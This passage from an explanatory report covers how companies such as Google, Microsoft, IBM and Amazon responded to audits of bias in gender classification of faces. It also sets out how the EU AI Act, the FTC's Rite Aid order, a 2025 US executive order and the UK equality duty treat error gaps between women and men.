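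Publicly naming companies in an audit can also make later audits harder. IBM removed face functions from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the re-test. Fewer developers could then build on flawed products, but outsiders could no longer easily test the systems that large customers were still using.

Several proposals in the US would have made results on tests such as Gender Shades a condition for approving face software. Raji and colleagues object that a good result can't justify selling a product, because every test leaves out some people and uses, though they think a bad result can justify stopping one. Their view seems right. Microsoft's software had a 0.25-point gap on celebrities' gender and a 29-point gap on their ages, which a buyer could not have predicted from the gender result.

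### Withdrawing the label

On 19 February 2020, Google's Vision service stopped labelling people in pictures as "man" or "woman" and began returning "person" instead. Google Cloud said it made the change because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias. The release notes, which run to December 2024, do not mention the labels being restored.

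Google had never offered a gender classifier for faces, so its decision to remove gender labels affected only general image labels, as VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* explains. Scheuerman, who had tested gender classifiers on photographs from Instagram, welcomed the decision but told VentureBeat that Google was probably trying to set itself apart from its competitors. The change also applies only to Cloud Vision, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash returned gender labels when Elobaid prompted it for people's gender.

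Microsoft withdrew a gender classifier from new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. It retired its labels for age, emotion, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up at the same time. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company explained that customers could misuse such labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

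Microsoft withdrew its gender classifier even though it had the best results in the August 2018 re-test, and it did not cite high error rates on women as a reason. Amazon, which had the worst results, kept selling one. Microsoft evidently did not consider a small error gap enough reason to keep offering gender labels.

Microsoft made an exception for products like Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to people who are blind or have low vision, and still uses such labels there. A wrong label may lead a user to address a woman as a man. But without the labels, users would have less information than sighted people, who routinely judge strangers' gender by appearance.

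IBM went furthest and left the face recognition market in June 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's murder. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) attributes the decision partly to Gender Shades. The audit was at most one cause among several, since the protests were about policing and Amazon and Microsoft restricted police use of their software that same month. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, IBM has also stopped making face analysis software.

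### Keeping the label with a warning

Amazon's Rekognition still returns a gender for each face. AWS tells developers that the label describes appearance, not identity. In its example, the software might label a male actor female if he wears a long-haired wig and earrings for a role. AWS recommends using the labels for aggregate statistics and advises against using them for decisions about someone's rights, privacy or access to services.

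Amazon's current guidance on gender is stricter than its earlier advice because it makes no exception for confident labels. This is an improvement, since a classifier can be confident and wrong. In January 2019 ITIF (2019), a technology think tank in Washington, quoted Amazon documentation that recommended a confidence of at least 99 per cent whenever a wrong classification could harm the person in the picture. Amazon therefore had a recommended level for labels such as gender, although Wood did not give it in his reply to the re-test that month. ITIF used the passage to argue that the re-test exaggerated the problem by ignoring confidence.

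Amazon words its warning about Rekognition's gender predictions as a recommendation, and developers can easily miss it. The reference page that lists everything Rekognition returns for a face has a caution next to the entry for emotions, but the entry for gender has only a link to another page.

Even for the recommended use, a customer needs the error rates for women and men to correct the totals, and the guidance gives neither.

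In the earlier formula for harm, n × e × d × (1 − c) × L, a better classifier lowers e, the error rate. Withdrawing the gender label reduces n, the number of faces scanned, to zero for that product. A warning can lower d, the share of wrong labels that change a decision. None of the three is sure to reduce total harm. A more accurate classifier may attract more customers, which would raise n, and a developer who loses Microsoft's label can switch to a less accurate free program such as DeepFace. Some uses should not exist, such as showing engineering job ads only to men. For those, only withdrawal could help, because better accuracy would exclude women more completely and a warning depends on the advertiser's goodwill.

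### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main legal rules do little to require companies to publish error rates, and none sets a maximum gap in error rates between groups.

| Rule | Does it require error rates by sex? | Does it set a permitted gap? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, from December 2027, if gender classifiers count as high-risk | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission's Rite Aid order | It requires tests for differences by sex, but only from Rite Aid | No |
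| US executive order on disparate impact (2025) | No | No |
| UK public sector equality duty | Not by name, but police must look for bias by sex | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act calls software that sorts people into categories by their faces or bodies "biometric categorisation", and its preamble gives sex as one example. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex or gender, so gender classifiers remain legal.

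It is unclear whether gender classifiers belong to the EU AI Act's "high-risk" class, to which most of the Act's duties apply. The class includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, so the phrase seems to cover gender classifiers. But the Act's preamble explains this entry by referring to the sensitive data listed in EU data protection law, which does not include sex, so a vendor could argue that its gender classifier is not high-risk.

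If gender classifiers count as high-risk under the Act, vendors must use representative data, check it for bias that could lead to discrimination, and document the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which customers will use it. The Act doesn't name women and men as groups, but a vendor could hardly document a gender classifier without giving results for both. Much of this documentation goes to regulators rather than the public. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number for that level or for the gap between women and men.

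These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics among the uses affected. A classifier lawfully on the market before then doesn't have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so a police force that buys a new system probably can't rely on the later deadline.

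Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses biometric categorisation has had to inform the people exposed to it, except in some police uses. This applies whether or not the classifier counts as high-risk. A shop whose advertising screen sorts passers-by into women and men must therefore tell them, but it does not have to disclose how often the screen is wrong.

Under the July amendment, companies may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary. Sex does not count as sensitive data, so the rule does little to hinder comparisons of error rates for women and men. Racial or ethnic origin is sensitive data, which makes it legally harder to test for the failure that Buolamwini and Gebru found among darker-skinned women than for the overall gap between women and men.

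### The Rite Aid order and disparate impact

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl, because of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the FTC pointed to higher false positive rates in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and to poor safeguards before the system went into use. The report also lists badly trained staff and low-quality pictures as causes of the problems.

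The regulator's figures compared shops, not women and men, but its complaint accused Rite Aid of ignoring the higher risk of misidentification that some customers face because of their race or gender. If the company wanted to use such a system after the ban, the order would require it to test the system's accuracy and consider whether errors fall disproportionately on people of a particular race, sex or age, or with a particular disability, though it sets no limit on the difference.

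The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in 2025. It matters to other companies because it rests on the argument that using face software without reasonable tests and safeguards can be unfair to consumers. The same argument could apply to an app that refuses women because of an untested gender classifier, though the FTC would have to show substantial injury, which an error rate alone would not establish.

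On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order against disparate-impact liability. Under this US legal doctrine, a practice can be illegal discrimination if it disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. A gap in error rates is typical evidence for such a claim, because developers rarely intend to mislabel women. Under the order, federal agencies must give these cases low priority, and several agencies, including the FTC, must review pending ones.

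An error gap can still be illegal under the executive order, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law and a president can't repeal a statute. A woman could still sue if her employer's face software kept failing on her, and so could a state with its own discrimination law. The executive order also doesn't affect claims of intentional discrimination, or the Rite Aid order, which rests on consumer protection law. But it makes federal agencies less likely to act on an error gap, or to ask a company for the figures that would reveal one.

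Some states and cities went further than the federal government. According to Raji and colleagues, California, Washington, San Francisco and Oakland were among those regulating or banning face recognition by early 2020. Campaigners often cited Gender Shades in these debates, although it had tested gender classification rather than face recognition.

### The equality duty on British police

In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires police forces and other public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, including discrimination by sex, race, age and gender reassignment. The duty governs how an authority makes a decision but doesn't prescribe the result.

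The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to face-recognition software in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had sued South Wales Police over cameras that compared passers-by in Cardiff with a watchlist. The court found that the force had breached the duty by never taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, and the judges understood the commercial reasons for this but held that secrecy did not release the police from their duty.

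After that judgment, a British police force that does not consider whether its software performs differently on women and men risks breaking the law, even if the software turns out to perform equally well on both. The court did not prescribe a test or measure. Measuring error rates by sex is the most obvious way to comply, and the National Physical Laboratory's test of the national database software gave police such figures. The duty would also apply if a force used a gender classifier to narrow a search.

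A police force does not automatically breach the equality duty by keeping software that it knows has a gap in error rates. The duty required police chiefs, for example, to properly consider the effect on women and ethnic minorities before reversing their 2024 increase in the search threshold. Under a separate part of the Equality Act, on indirect discrimination, the test is whether the disadvantage was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A court could therefore accept a larger gap in a search for a murderer than in a search for a shoplifter.
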